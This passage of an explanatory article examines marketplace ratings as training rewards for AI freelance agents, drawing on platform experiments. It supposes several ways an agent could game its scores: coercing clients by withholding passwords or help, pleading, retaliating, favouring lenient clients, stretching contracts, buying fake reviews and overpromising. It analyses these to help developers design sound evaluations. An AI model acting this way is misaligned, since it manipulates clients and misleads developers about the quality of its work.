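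Upwork also lets a worker hide a bad review, but only if the worker refunds the client in full. Anyone training or measuring an agent should record the client's first rating and keep it, whatever the two sides agree afterwards. A later rating can be stored separately as evidence of whether the agent repaired its mistake.

### Airbnb reveals both reviews at once

The best evidence on double-blind rating comes from Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other. Until 2014, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyzes an experiment from May and June 2014 in which Airbnb randomly assigned hosts to the old system or a double-blind one. Because the assignment was random, different habits in different countries could not explain the results, though they might explain those from MercadoLivre.

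The changes were in the expected direction but small:

| Outcome | Effect of revealing reviews simultaneously |
|---|---|
| Average rating by guests | 0.25% lower |
| Share of guests' ratings with five stars | from 74% to 73% |
| Share of guests' reviews with negative text | from 13% to 14% |
| Rate at which guests gave hosts one star | 31% lower |

The last row seems to contradict the others. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, attribute this result to less retaliation by guests, some of whom had been giving one star to hosts who criticized them. Open reviews had therefore distorted ratings in both directions, by discouraging mild criticism and by producing some very low scores that had more to do with a quarrel than with the room. A developer who treated every one-star rating as a report of bad work would misread the ones given in retaliation.

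Guests and hosts also wrote more reviews under the new system, and they wrote them sooner. Once one side had submitted a review, the other could read it only by submitting its own, and curiosity seems to have prompted people to do so. Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the time between the first and second review fell by 35%. This eases the worry raised by laboratory experiments, in which blind rating had reduced the number of ratings.

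A fall of 0.25% is about a hundredth of a star. If fear of a bad review in return were the main reason for generous ratings, removing that fear should have lowered them much more. On the freelance platform, where workers could not retaliate with ratings, Filippas and colleagues attributed about 0.6 stars of the rise to falling standards. Retaliation does happen, but it probably explains only a small part of why ratings are so high.

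Fradkin and colleagues also found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem that arises when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones and so keep choosing bad ones. If the reviews had become more informative, guests should have moved away from poor hosts, but the experiment detected no such shift, perhaps because the ratings changed too little for guests to notice. Airbnb still extended the system to the whole site in July 2014 and kept it.

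### Clients who leave no rating

Hiding reviews until both are in does nothing about people who never write one. Holtz and Fradkin give review rates of 69% for Airbnb guests and 79% for hosts. Dissatisfied buyers are less willing to rate, as they were on the freelance platform, so the missing ratings add bias as well as noise. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) point out in *Learning from Online Ratings* that this makes it hard to work out the average experience from the ratings alone.

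In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) proposed a seller score that takes account of buyers who leave no rating. eBay's usual score divides a seller's positive ratings by the total of positive and negative ratings. Their score, the effective percent positive, divides positive ratings by all transactions. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first has made 120 sales and the second 150. Both score 99% on the usual measure, but on the new one the first scores 82.5% (99/120) and the second 66% (99/150). The first seller had 20 silent buyers and the second had 50, and some of those extra 30 probably had a complaint.

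Nosko and Tadelis then tested the measure in an experiment on eBay. Search results for a randomly chosen group of buyers gave more prominence to sellers with a high effective percent positive. These buyers were more likely to buy again than buyers who saw the ordinary results. Since people tend to return to a site after good experiences, this suggests that silence contained information about quality. The test is more convincing than a comparison of one kind of rating with another, because it used what buyers did later. eBay also did not show the measure to sellers, so they had no reason to try to raise it.

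That last condition would not hold if a developer used the measure to train an agent. Suppose two agents each do 150 jobs and satisfy 120 clients, and no dissatisfied client leaves a positive rating. If 70% of the first agent's satisfied clients rate it, it has 84 positive ratings and scores 56%. If the second agent sends reminders and gets 90% of its satisfied clients to rate it, it has 108 and scores 72%, though its work is no better. Training would therefore reinforce sending reminders. To compare agents, the developer could send every client the same reminder and forbid the agents to send their own. Even then, the agents would need similar clients, since a busy firm may be less likely to leave a rating than a hobbyist, whichever agent did the work.

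### Paying for the missing reviews

Another approach is to pay people who would otherwise not leave a review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyzes an Airbnb experiment that ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 650,000 homes that had no reviews yet. If a guest had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the homes, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review, good or bad.

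The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37.1%. The average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars, and the share of five-star reviews fell from 62.9% to 58.0%. The coupon seemed to have produced the critical reviews that were missing.

Later guests were no better off, though. Those who stayed at homes in the coupon group booked slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, an average of 5.51 instead of 5.59. Homes given five stars by a guest in the coupon group also got later ratings about 0.02 stars lower than homes given five stars without a coupon on offer. So a five-star rating in the coupon group was a somewhat weaker sign of quality, even though five-star ratings made up a smaller share of the total in that group. Fradkin and Holtz argue that the inflated ratings led some later guests to choose worse homes.

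Both differences are small. Fradkin and Holtz caution that the second comparison covers only homes whose guests chose to write a review, and that those guests differed between the two groups. The main result is still a useful warning, because a developer who saw the review rate rise and the average rating fall would naturally conclude that the ratings had become more honest. In a summary of *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin called the result a "second failure to find benefits from a reputation system change on Airbnb".

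The coupon also failed to bring in reviews of many of the worst stays. Among guests offered the coupon, those who wrote a review were less likely to have complained to Airbnb during their trip than those who wrote none. A developer who pays clients to rate an agent should therefore also look for failures in other records, such as complaints, refund requests, or whether the client uses the agent again.

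### What an agent could hold over a client

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so any conclusions about agents are inferences. Once the agent in the server example has installed the drivers, it might have four ways to push the client toward a five-star rating. It could rate the client, if the platform lets workers do so. It could withhold something the client still needs, such as the administrator password or the configuration files. It could offer or refuse help when the drivers next need updating. It could also plead for a better rating, as human freelancers presumably did with some of the 20% of clients who reported feeling pressure to rate more positively.

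Double-blind rating addresses only retaliation, and only partly. The agent cannot retaliate against a rating it hasn't seen, but it can guess from an irritated message that a bad one is coming and give the client a low rating first. Under Upwork's rules, it can also delay publication of a bad review by up to 14 days by withholding its own.

Under double-blind rating, the agent can also still check whether the client kept a bargain. Suppose the agent submits its own review first and then promises to send the password in return for five stars. Both reviews become visible as soon as the client submits one, so the agent can check the rating before sending the password. A one-sided rating that workers see only as part of an average, like eBay's detailed ratings, would make such a bargain much harder to enforce.

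| What the agent could use | Double-blind ratings | One-sided ratings that the agent sees only as an average |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rating of the client | Cannot respond to the client's rating, but can guess it | Removed, if the agent has no other way to rate clients |
| Unfinished files or passwords | Remains | Harder to make conditional on a good rating |
| Future help | Remains | Harder to make conditional on a good rating |
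| Pleas | Remain | Remain |

Training weakens the protection that hidden ratings give. A human seller who never learns a buyer's rating can't carry out a threat selectively, and may stop making threats. An AI agent's training uses the rating even if the agent never sees it. If clients believe a hint that the password might be delayed and give better ratings as a result, training makes the hint more likely, even if the agent never learns which clients gave in.

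However, if the developer rewards each job separately, training does not directly reinforce retaliation, because the rating for a job is already fixed by the time the agent punishes the client. Training can reinforce retaliation if the reward covers a long series of jobs and later clients can see how the agent treated earlier ones. On eBay, buyers could look up a seller's history of answering complaints with negative ratings, which gave sellers a reason to retaliate even when it could not change the rating they had just received.

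A developer can remove most of these means of influence by having the agent hand over every file and password before the client gives a rating, giving the agent no way to rate the client, and keeping it out of the conversation in which the client gives the rating. Another agent or a person provides any later support, regardless of the rating. The agent can still plead for a good rating by asking for five stars or describing its hard work at any point during the job, and the developer would have to read the messages to deal with this.

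## The same work, different clients

An agent that never pleads with clients or threatens them can still raise its scores by working for people who are easier to please. How much it can gain this way depends on how differently clients treat the same work. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients pay small sums for short tasks such as transcribing audio or categorizing text, is a good place to study these differences because clients there can refuse to pay for any reason and still keep the work. Workers cannot appeal, and each rejection lowers an approval rating that clients can use to screen them.

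### Whether the client pays

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, had one person work for both good and bad clients. They sorted the clients using Turkopticon, an independent browser add-on where workers rate clients from one to five on generosity, fairness, communication and promptness. They counted clients as good if every score was above three, and as bad if every score was below three and the pay score was below two. One research assistant picked tasks from good, bad and unrated clients in random order. A second assistant, who couldn't see the ratings, did the tasks and was told to do them all diligently.

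| Client's reputation | Tasks submitted | Tasks rejected | Average wait for a decision | Average earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 1.3% | 1.7 days | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | 4.3% | 2.3 days | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 7.1% | 3.7 days | $1.99 |

Bad clients rejected 15 of their 211 tasks and good clients rejected three of 223, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference between bad and unrated clients could easily be due to chance. Good clients also paid about 40% more per hour, even though good and bad clients advertised the same average pay of about 28 cents a task. Benson and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the gap in hourly earnings to rejected work and the rest to the bad clients' tasks typically taking nearly twice as long.

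The assistant did different tasks for each group of clients, and longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, so some of the extra rejections may have been deserved. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat acceptance as a measure of quality. If two workers were as careful as the assistant, and one worked for good clients and the other for bad ones, the first would have 98.7% of tasks accepted and the second 92.9%. A developer who saw only those figures might conclude that the second worker failed five times as often.

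At the other extreme, Benson and colleagues mention that some clients on Mechanical Turk may do little quality control and pay for everything. A fair client accepts diligent work, but an inattentive one accepts bad work too. An agent that trained on acceptance and could choose its clients would do best with inattentive ones, because they would accept its work without the effort of being careful.

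Human workers already choose their clients with some care. In another experiment, Benson and colleagues set up 36 client accounts and used reviews copied from real clients to give 12 of them a good reputation and 12 a bad one. The accounts took turns offering 20 cents for listing the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. On the third day, a worker noticed the similarities between the accounts and posted a list of them on Reddit. Excluding the last 12 hours, clients with good reputations received work 84% faster than those with bad ones. The quality of the work did not depend on the client's reputation, with between 61% and 63% of submissions free of errors in all three groups.

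Turkopticon's servers also went down seven times during the period Benson and colleagues studied. During the outages, workers withdrew from little-known clients with good ratings, while clients with bad ratings were largely unaffected, presumably because the people working for them had never checked. In a survey of 100 workers, 55 named Turkopticon when asked how they judged an unfamiliar client, whereas an AI agent could check every client before every task.

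It is sensible for a person trying to earn a living to avoid clients who don't pay, and a developer who wants an agent to make money would want the agent to avoid them too. But the agent's earnings would then depend on its choice of clients as well as on its work, and the developer could not tell from its total earnings which had improved.

### Who the client thinks did the work

Scores can also depend on who the worker appears to be. In late 2015, ratings on TaskRabbit and Fiverr differed slightly by workers' apparent race. The data covered 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, where people hire help with errands and household jobs, and 9,788 on Fiverr, where freelancers sell online services starting at $5. People recruited through Mechanical Turk judged each worker's race from the profile photo, if it showed a recognizable person. On TaskRabbit, the average rating was 0.98 out of 1 for workers who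 appeared white and 0.97 for those who appeared Black. On Fiverr, the averages were 3.3 and 3.0 out of 5, and the medians were 4.8 and 4.6. Both differences remained after adjusting for other profile information, such as how long the worker had been on the site.

The 0.3-star gap on Fiverr probably overstates how differently clients rated workers. An average so far below the median suggests that many workers with no ratings were counted as having zero stars, and Black workers on Fiverr also received fewer reviews. Nobody compared the work itself, so these figures alone can't prove that clients rated equal work differently.

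A home-repair platform in the United States and Canada provides stronger evidence, because it abruptly replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or thumbs down. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied the change in a 2025 *Nature* paper. Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* reports that the study covered 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings. Under the old scale, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* adds that white workers received the top rating 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%. The platform used average ratings to set each worker's share of the revenue from later jobs, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

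With thumbs up or down, 95.9% of ratings for white workers were positive, compared with 95.4% for the others, and workers who joined after the switch had no racial gap in earnings for the same job. But the platform also changed the question at the same time, asking customers whether they would use the contractor again, so the new wording may have helped as well as the shorter scale.

The research team also ran online experiments in which people rated identical work by white or non-white workers. Bias was again smaller with two rating options than with five. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes a further test in which people kept the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racial bias, this also raised the ratings of non-white workers. Asking people whether the work was good enough,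 rather than how good it was, seems to help. The team studied only male workers and calls for replication.

A scale on which more than 95% of answers are positive shows little bias, but it also shows little difference in quality. Clients who would once have taken off a star now give a thumbs up, whether their reason was prejudice or merely adequate work. Franklin reports the team's reply that little is lost, because about 85% of customers were giving five stars anyway. That is a good argument about workers' pay, but it is less persuasive for a developer trying to tell a decent agent from an excellent one, since Garg and Johari got more informative ratings by describing in words what each level meant.

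*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests asking several yes-or-no questions about well-defined criteria as a compromise. For the server job, the questions could be whether the server detects the graphics card, whether the machine-learning software runs, and whether the work arrived on time.

An AI agent's profile can have a name, picture and life story that suggest a race, even though the agent has none. If clients rate the same work higher under one name than another, a developer who tries many profiles and keeps the best-scoring one will raise the agent's rating without improving its work. An agent that can edit its own profile could learn to do the same. Giving every agent the same plain profile would prevent this, at least in a comparison between agents.

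### What the price and the hire depend on

The amount a client pays depends on things unrelated to quality even more than acceptance or ratings do. Suppose three firms hire an agent to install graphics drivers, and it does the job equally well each time. The first firm has set aside $400 and accepts the agent's opening bid. The second receives twenty bids and negotiates the price down to $120. The third pays $600 because it has four servers. The agent earned the most per job from the third firm and the most per server from the first, but neither figure measures the quality of the installation.

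An agent whose reward was the amount paid would learn to look for large projects and generous budgets, and to bargain hard. If the developer could measure the size of each job, dividing the payment by it would correct for size, but not for budgets or bargaining. Researchers include several such influences when they try to explain freelancers' pay. *The Global Platform Economy*, for example, models pay as depending on wages in the freelancer's own country and the number of applicants for the job, as well as on experience and reputation.

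The receipt experiment suggests how much price can vary without a difference in quality. Benson and colleagues used earlier research on how Mechanical Turk workers respond to pay to estimate what each client would have had to offer to attract workers equally fast. The client with a good reputation could offer 20 cents, the one with no reputation would need to offer 37 cents, and the one with a bad reputation 59 cents. The receipts came back about equally accurate for all three, so the extra 39 cents from the client with a bad reputation, compared with the one with a good reputation, would have compensated workers for the risk that the client was bad.

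Being hired is no steadier a signal than price, because what clients look for has changed. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork workers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. To predict how many contracts each worker would get, they built a model for each quarter using four kinds of information: the worker's description of their skills, their education and past employment, their reputation on the platform, and their posted hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind contributed to the predictions, and compared job categories that AI could affect strongly, such as legal translation, with those it could hardly affect, such as photography.

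After the release of ChatGPT, the combined contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters the changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories, so at least some of the contributions had to fall. This explains part of the decline in skills, credentials and reputation. The rise in the contribution of price is more revealing because it happened despite the fall in demand.

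A higher contribution from price could mean that clients had started to see a high rate as a sign of quality. Siddiq and Zhang checked whether demand had moved toward expensive or cheap workers, and found that it had moved toward cheap ones. In the last four quarters, higher-priced workers' lead in demand over lower-priced ones shrank by about 8% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the figure was about 3%, which could be due to chance.

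These estimates use profiles and hourly rates from March 2026 and leave out workers who had closed their accounts by then. Siddiq and Zhang also couldn't follow individual clients, so they couldn't tell whether existing clients had become more sensitive to price or more price-sensitive clients had arrived. Either way, a translator who got many contracts in 2021 probably owed them more to skills and reputation than one who got as many in 2026. A developer who compared an agent's hiring record with those of earlier freelancers would be comparing workers chosen by clients who weighed price, skills and reputation differently.

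Hiring would be an especially poor reward signal for an agent that sets its own price. Agents can afford to work cheaply, and underbidding is easier than translating better. A developer couldn't treat a high price as a sign of skill either. On Upwork, workers in the top half for hourly rates were only slightly more likely than others to be in the top half for skills, credentials and reputation, with a correlation of 0.07.

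### What an agent gains by choosing its clients

Suppose half of an agent's clients are strict and half are lenient. For work of the same quality, the strict clients give 3.5 stars on average and the lenient ones give 4.8. The agent can try to do better work, which every client would rate 0.2 stars higher, or it can keep its work the same and work for a larger share of lenient clients.

| What the agent does | Share of lenient clients | Average rating |
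|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 50% | 4.15 |
| Does better work | 50% | 4.35 |
| Does the same work for more lenient clients | 80% | 4.54 |

Raising the share of lenient clients by 30 percentage points adds 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 stars to the average rating, almost twice as much as the real improvement adds. The numbers are invented, and the gap between strict and lenient clients would be smaller on a platform where nearly everyone gets five stars. But better work would also raise ratings less there, because few could go any higher.

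An agent can learn this without any notion of leniency. When it bids on jobs itself, training also reinforces its choice of jobs. If clients who write short, cheerful posts tend to give five stars, training would make the agent more likely to bid on those posts, much as some chat models trained on users' approval have learned to pick out susceptible users. The agent could also turn down a job after a demanding first message, quote a high price to clients who seem fussy, or abandon a project once the client starts to complain. A developer would need records of the jobs the agent declined or abandoned, as well as those it finished, to notice any of this.

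### Scoring each job against the client's own average

The natural reply is to correct for leniency:

adjusted rating = rating − the client's average rating of all its workers

If the strict clients in the example give workers an average rating of 3.5 and the lenient ones give 4.8, the agent's original work gets an adjusted rating of zero from both groups. The agent then gains nothing by finding more lenient clients, while the better work gets an adjusted rating of 0.2 from both groups.

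Researchers use a similar correction when many people rate the same things. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) compares each listener's scores for speech recordings with the average that other listeners gave the same recordings. If a listener scores 0.4 points higher than the others on average, it subtracts 0.4 from each of that listener's scores. This works because each recording has many listeners. A freelance job has only one client, so the developer can only compare the client's rating with those the same client gave other workers for different jobs. The client's average then reflects how good those workers were as well as how lenient the client is.

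Film ratings can go wrong in this way. Better films attract more knowledgeable and critical viewers, and so get lower scores than they deserve, according to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership. The remedy was to measure each viewer's strictness against other people's ratings of the same films. Comparing each viewer's overall average with everyone else's would have made critical viewers look less strict than they were, because they had watched better films.

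On a marketplace, the simple correction would also give an agent a new reason to favor clients who are used to bad work. Suppose two clients both rate honestly, but one hires excellent workers and gives 4.8 stars on average, while the other hires poor ones and gives 3.5. An agent whose work deserves 4.2 gets an adjusted rating of −0.6 from the first client and +0.7 from the second. If it raises the second client's share of its jobs from 50% to 80%, its average adjusted rating goes up by 0.39, the same amount it gained from lenient clients before the correction.

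A better method estimates the workers' quality and the clients' strictness together. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses one such method, the many-facet Rasch model, on ratings of hateful comments. Applied to freelance work, the model would take roughly this form:

log-odds of the higher of two neighboring ratings = quality of the work − strictness of the client − difficulty of reaching that rating

If ratings follow this pattern, a worker's estimated quality doesn't depend on which clients gave the ratings. But the model can separate quality from strictness only if different clients have rated some of the same workers. Suppose agent A averages 4.6 stars with one group of clients, agent B averages 4.3 with another, and no worker has served both groups. The ratings would look the same whether A is better or its clients are more lenient. Human freelancers who had worked for both groups could make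 the groups' ratings comparable, but only if they worked equally well for both.

Many clients post only a job or two, which makes their strictness hard to estimate. The usual solution is to trust a client's own record more as it grows, and otherwise assume the client is about average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this to reward models, using the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters truly differ from one another and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for one rater. Suppose clients' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and a single rating varies by another 0.8 stars for other reasons. After n ratings, V is 0.64/n. For a client who is really 0.6 stars more generous than average, the correction would work out as follows:

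| Past ratings by the client | Weight on the client's own record | Leniency removed, on average | Leniency left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.60 stars |
| 2 | 44% | 0.26 stars | 0.34 stars |
| 20 | 89% | 0.53 stars | 0.07 stars |

This is a sensible compromise for an evaluation in which agents don't choose their clients, because the remaining errors tend to cancel out over many clients. An agent that does choose could seek out new clients who seem generous, since the correction hardly changes their ratings. Raj's results give developers little basis for predicting a new client's leniency from personal traits. Of six traits, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a detectable link with how people used the rating scale, and it explained about 2% of the variation in their baseline scores.

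Raj tested the correction on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model's typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everyone and 23.3 points, or 8.58% lower, with personal corrections. In a training test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the chatbot had moved some way from its starting behavior, but the corrected reward did not. This is encouraging for training, although the chatbot could not choose who rated it.

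Even a long record can mislead if it consists mostly of the agent's own jobs. If an agent does all of a client's work, its adjusted ratings from that client always average zero, no matter how good its work is. Leaving the agent's own jobs out of the client's average solves this only if the client has also hired others.

A correction for leniency also assumes that a client is equally generous to everyone. If a client rates Black workers lower than white workers for the same work, subtracting the same average from both leaves the gap unchanged. Clients also differ in taste. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people comparing pieces of work of different quality agreed with the majority of the other judges only 66.2% of the time. An agent that found clients who liked its style would get better ratings from them even after a perfect correction for leniency.

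It is simpler for the developer to assign jobs at random, so that the agent can't learn to pick lenient clients. Any difference in how lenient two agents' clients are is then due to luck. In the earlier example, two equally good agents with 100 jobs each would typically differ by about 0.09 stars for this reason. That is small enough for a real difference of 0.2 stars to be visible, though other noise in the ratings would require more jobs. Correcting for clients' averages then becomes useful again to reduce the noise.

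On an open marketplace, the developer can't fully control which agent works for which client, because clients also choose whom to hire. But the developer could recruit clients who agree to take whichever agent they get. It could also pay for two agents to do the same job and ask the client to rate both results without knowing which agent did which. The client's leniency would then cancel out when the two ratings are compared, so the developer wouldn't need to estimate it.

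## How freelancers and sellers game their scores

Assigning jobs at random stops an agent from choosing lenient clients, but freelancers and online sellers have found other ways to raise their scores. They tailor their applications, time their contracts, buy reviews and invent jobs. An AI agent could do some of this with the access it needs for ordinary work, but it would need money or extra accounts for the rest.

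### Hiding the formula

A platform can make gaming harder by keeping its scoring formula secret. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied workers on a large freelance platform where nearly everyone had close to five stars, which made it hard for the platform to decide which workers to suggest to clients. The platform then introduced a new score without explaining how it worked.

Rahman summarized the workers' experience in *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (Marxist Sociology, 2021). After a project, some workers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Workers could not appeal their scores, and those who thought they had figured out the formula found this hard to confirm, because the formula had changed or other workers had seen different results. One of the most successful workers compared the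 score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

Freelancers' reactions to their scores depended on how much they needed the platform for income and whether their scores had dropped. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others cut back their activity. Those who needed the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to pay them elsewhere, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who didn't need it looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

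The platform made its score harder to game, but it earned nothing from jobs that workers and clients took off the platform, and it risked losing workers altogether. Rahman's account doesn't show that the hidden score identified good workers better than the stars had. The private deals would also have kept useful records out of the platform's data, since a client who agrees to pay a worker directly is probably satisfied.

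Keeping the scoring formula secret works less well against AI training than against people. Suppose a tactic raises the average score for a job by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores vary from job to job with a standard deviation of 0.3. A freelancer who uses the tactic on ten jobs and not on ten others can't detect the effect, because chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two averages by 0.13. If many copies of an agent together do 2,000 jobs and use the tactic on half of them, chance shifts the difference by only about 0.013. Training can then reinforce the tactic even if neither the agent nor its developer works out the formula. To prevent this, the platform would have to withhold the scores as well as the formula from whoever trains the agent.

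Secrecy also makes the records harder for a developer to interpret. The platform studied in Rahman's book *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), which calls it TalentFinder, reserved the right to remove any feedback that in its judgment "negatively affects our marketplace". A developer who got ratings from such a platform could not tell which were missing or why.

### Timing a contract

Upwork now publishes an outline of its Job Success Score. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the basic formula:

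score = (successful outcomes − negative outcomes) / total outcomes

Upwork usually doesn't count a short job as an outcome if the client leaves no feedback. But if the client's payments continue for more than 90 days after the first one, the job counts as a success even without feedback. Each 90-day period with a payment also counts as an extra job, up to a maximum weight of eight jobs.

Suppose an agent has 16 successes and four failures, which gives a score of 60%. If it completes another short job and the client says nothing, the score stays at 60%. If it saves a small part of the same job for day 91 and the client pays for it then, the score becomes 13/21, or 62%. If it keeps a client paying for about two years, the contract can count as eight successes and raise the score to 20/28, or 71%. (These figures ignore the extra weight Upwork gives to jobs with higher earnings.)

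Upwork has a good reason for the rule, since clients seldom keep paying someone whose work they dislike. For human freelancers, repeat payments are probably better evidence than a lack of feedback. But an agent trained on the score would have a reason to stretch out work that it could finish in a day. It would also gain from any tactic that kept unhappy clients from leaving feedback, because their short jobs would then drop out of the calculation.

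### Buying a reputation

Some sellers buy good ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy their products and leave positive reviews in return for payment. They collected data on these groups by hand and tracked the products' ratings, prices, advertising and sales rank on Amazon.

Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview of this work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, describes a significant but short-lived rise in average ratings and the number of reviews. They used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of ratings from other causes of higher sales, and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. After sellers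 stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

Suppose a freelance agent has 40 ratings that average 4.2 stars. If it buys 20 five-star ratings, its average rises to 4.47, the same as if it had earned those ratings on 20 real jobs. At $25 per fake rating, this costs $500. That may be cheaper than learning to do the work better, especially if the agent's mistakes are hard to fix.

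Researchers can identify products with bought reviews by the reviewers they share, because sellers tend to buy from the same small pool of people, according to Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*. A developer could run the same check on an agent's clients. It would be a warning sign if several agents had the same few clients and those clients hired no one else.

On Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, sellers could promise a rebate to every customer who wrote a detailed review, whether it was positive or negative. The average rebate was about 20 cents, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Sellers could choose whether to offer the rebate but not who received it, and shoppers could see the offer before they bought.

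Such an offer can be a sign of quality. Suppose two new sellers each pay $10 in rebates and receive 50 reviews. The first satisfies 95% of its customers and gets about 47 good reviews and three bad ones. The second satisfies 60% and gets 30 good reviews and 20 bad ones. The reviews help the first seller's reputation but hurt the second's. If sellers know how good they are, the second shouldn't offer the rebate, so shoppers can reasonably take the offer as a sign of a good seller.

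*Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) found evidence on Taobao that offering a rebate for reviews signals a seller's quality. Items with the rebate had nearly 30% higher sales, but better sellers were more likely to offer it, so some of the extra sales may reflect the sellers' quality rather than the rebate. In a model by Li (2010), however, good and bad sellers may both offer rebates, in which case the offer doesn't help buyers tell them apart. The reviews still show which sellers are good, and the prospect of honest reviews pushes bad sellers to improve.

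The theory may also help explain why Airbnb's $25 coupon did not benefit later guests. Airbnb randomly chose the homes whose guests got the offer, so the offer carried no information about the host, whereas a Taobao seller's decision to pay was informative.

An AI agent might not make that decision for the same reasons as a seller. It may not know how good its work is, and if its developer pays for the rebates without subtracting them from the reward, a bad agent has no reason not to offer them. A developer who wants more feedback could still copy Taobao's rule by paying every client the same amount for any review. The agent should not choose which clients get the offer, because it could raise its average rating by paying only those who seem pleased.

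### Applications that no longer show effort

A client has to hire a freelancer before rating them. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for a job with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what clients could learn from these proposals before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

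Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal. Criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same worker got no credit on those criteria. The total ranged from 0 to 18. They also used click records to measure the time between opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

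| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 if written with the platform's AI tool) |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) improvement in the proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |
| Time spent on the proposal and its score | more time, higher score | more time, lower score with the AI tool |

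Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal took time, and workers who spent that time were more likely to finish the job with five stars, so clients could use the proposal to help predict how well the worker would do the job. Both before and after ChatGPT, a hired worker who had spent twice as long on the application was a little over three percentage points more likely to earn a five-star completion. But clients can't see how long a worker spent, and they can no longer infer it from a good proposal.

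Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals. Clients in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability partly from the effort workers put into their proposals, so they would have underrated any capable workers who disliked writing them.

Another study of the same platform found less damage to the market as a whole. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared the months before and after Freelancer.com introduced its AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The link between a tailored proposal and a private chat with the client weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Proposals written without the tool lost value too. Yet the study found no change in how many jobs clients filled, how many the workers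 completed, or what the jobs paid. Clients seem to have relied more on other information, since the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a chat grew 22% stronger. The study covered only about five months after the launch, and a completed job may still have been done poorly.

As clients rely more on reputation, there is more to gain from manipulating it. An agent may get little advantage from writing perfect proposals if its competitors do too, but an inflated rating still makes it stand out.

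Being hired is therefore a poor reward signal even for an agent that can't underbid its competitors. An agent can send thousands of proposals and learn from the replies without doing any jobs, so training would improve its proposals long before it improved its work. Writing a better proposal also takes the agent almost no extra effort. The agent might start to promise things it can't deliver, as agents competing for sales have done in simulations.

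The hiring rate is also hard to use for evaluation. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%. An agent with a freelancer's 2021 success rate would now win jobs far more often than most of its competitors. A developer could compare two agents by having both apply for similar jobs in the same week at the same price. This would be a useful measure of their ability to win jobs, but it wouldn't measure the quality of their work.

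### What the rules forbid

Upwork bans most of the direct ways to manipulate feedback. Its *What is feedback building* prohibits gifts, threats, fake jobs, hiring oneself from another account, and offering refunds or free work in exchange for a good review. A first violation may lead only to a warning or temporary suspension, but serious or repeated violations can lead to a permanent block. Workers may ask for honest feedback if they don't apply pressure.

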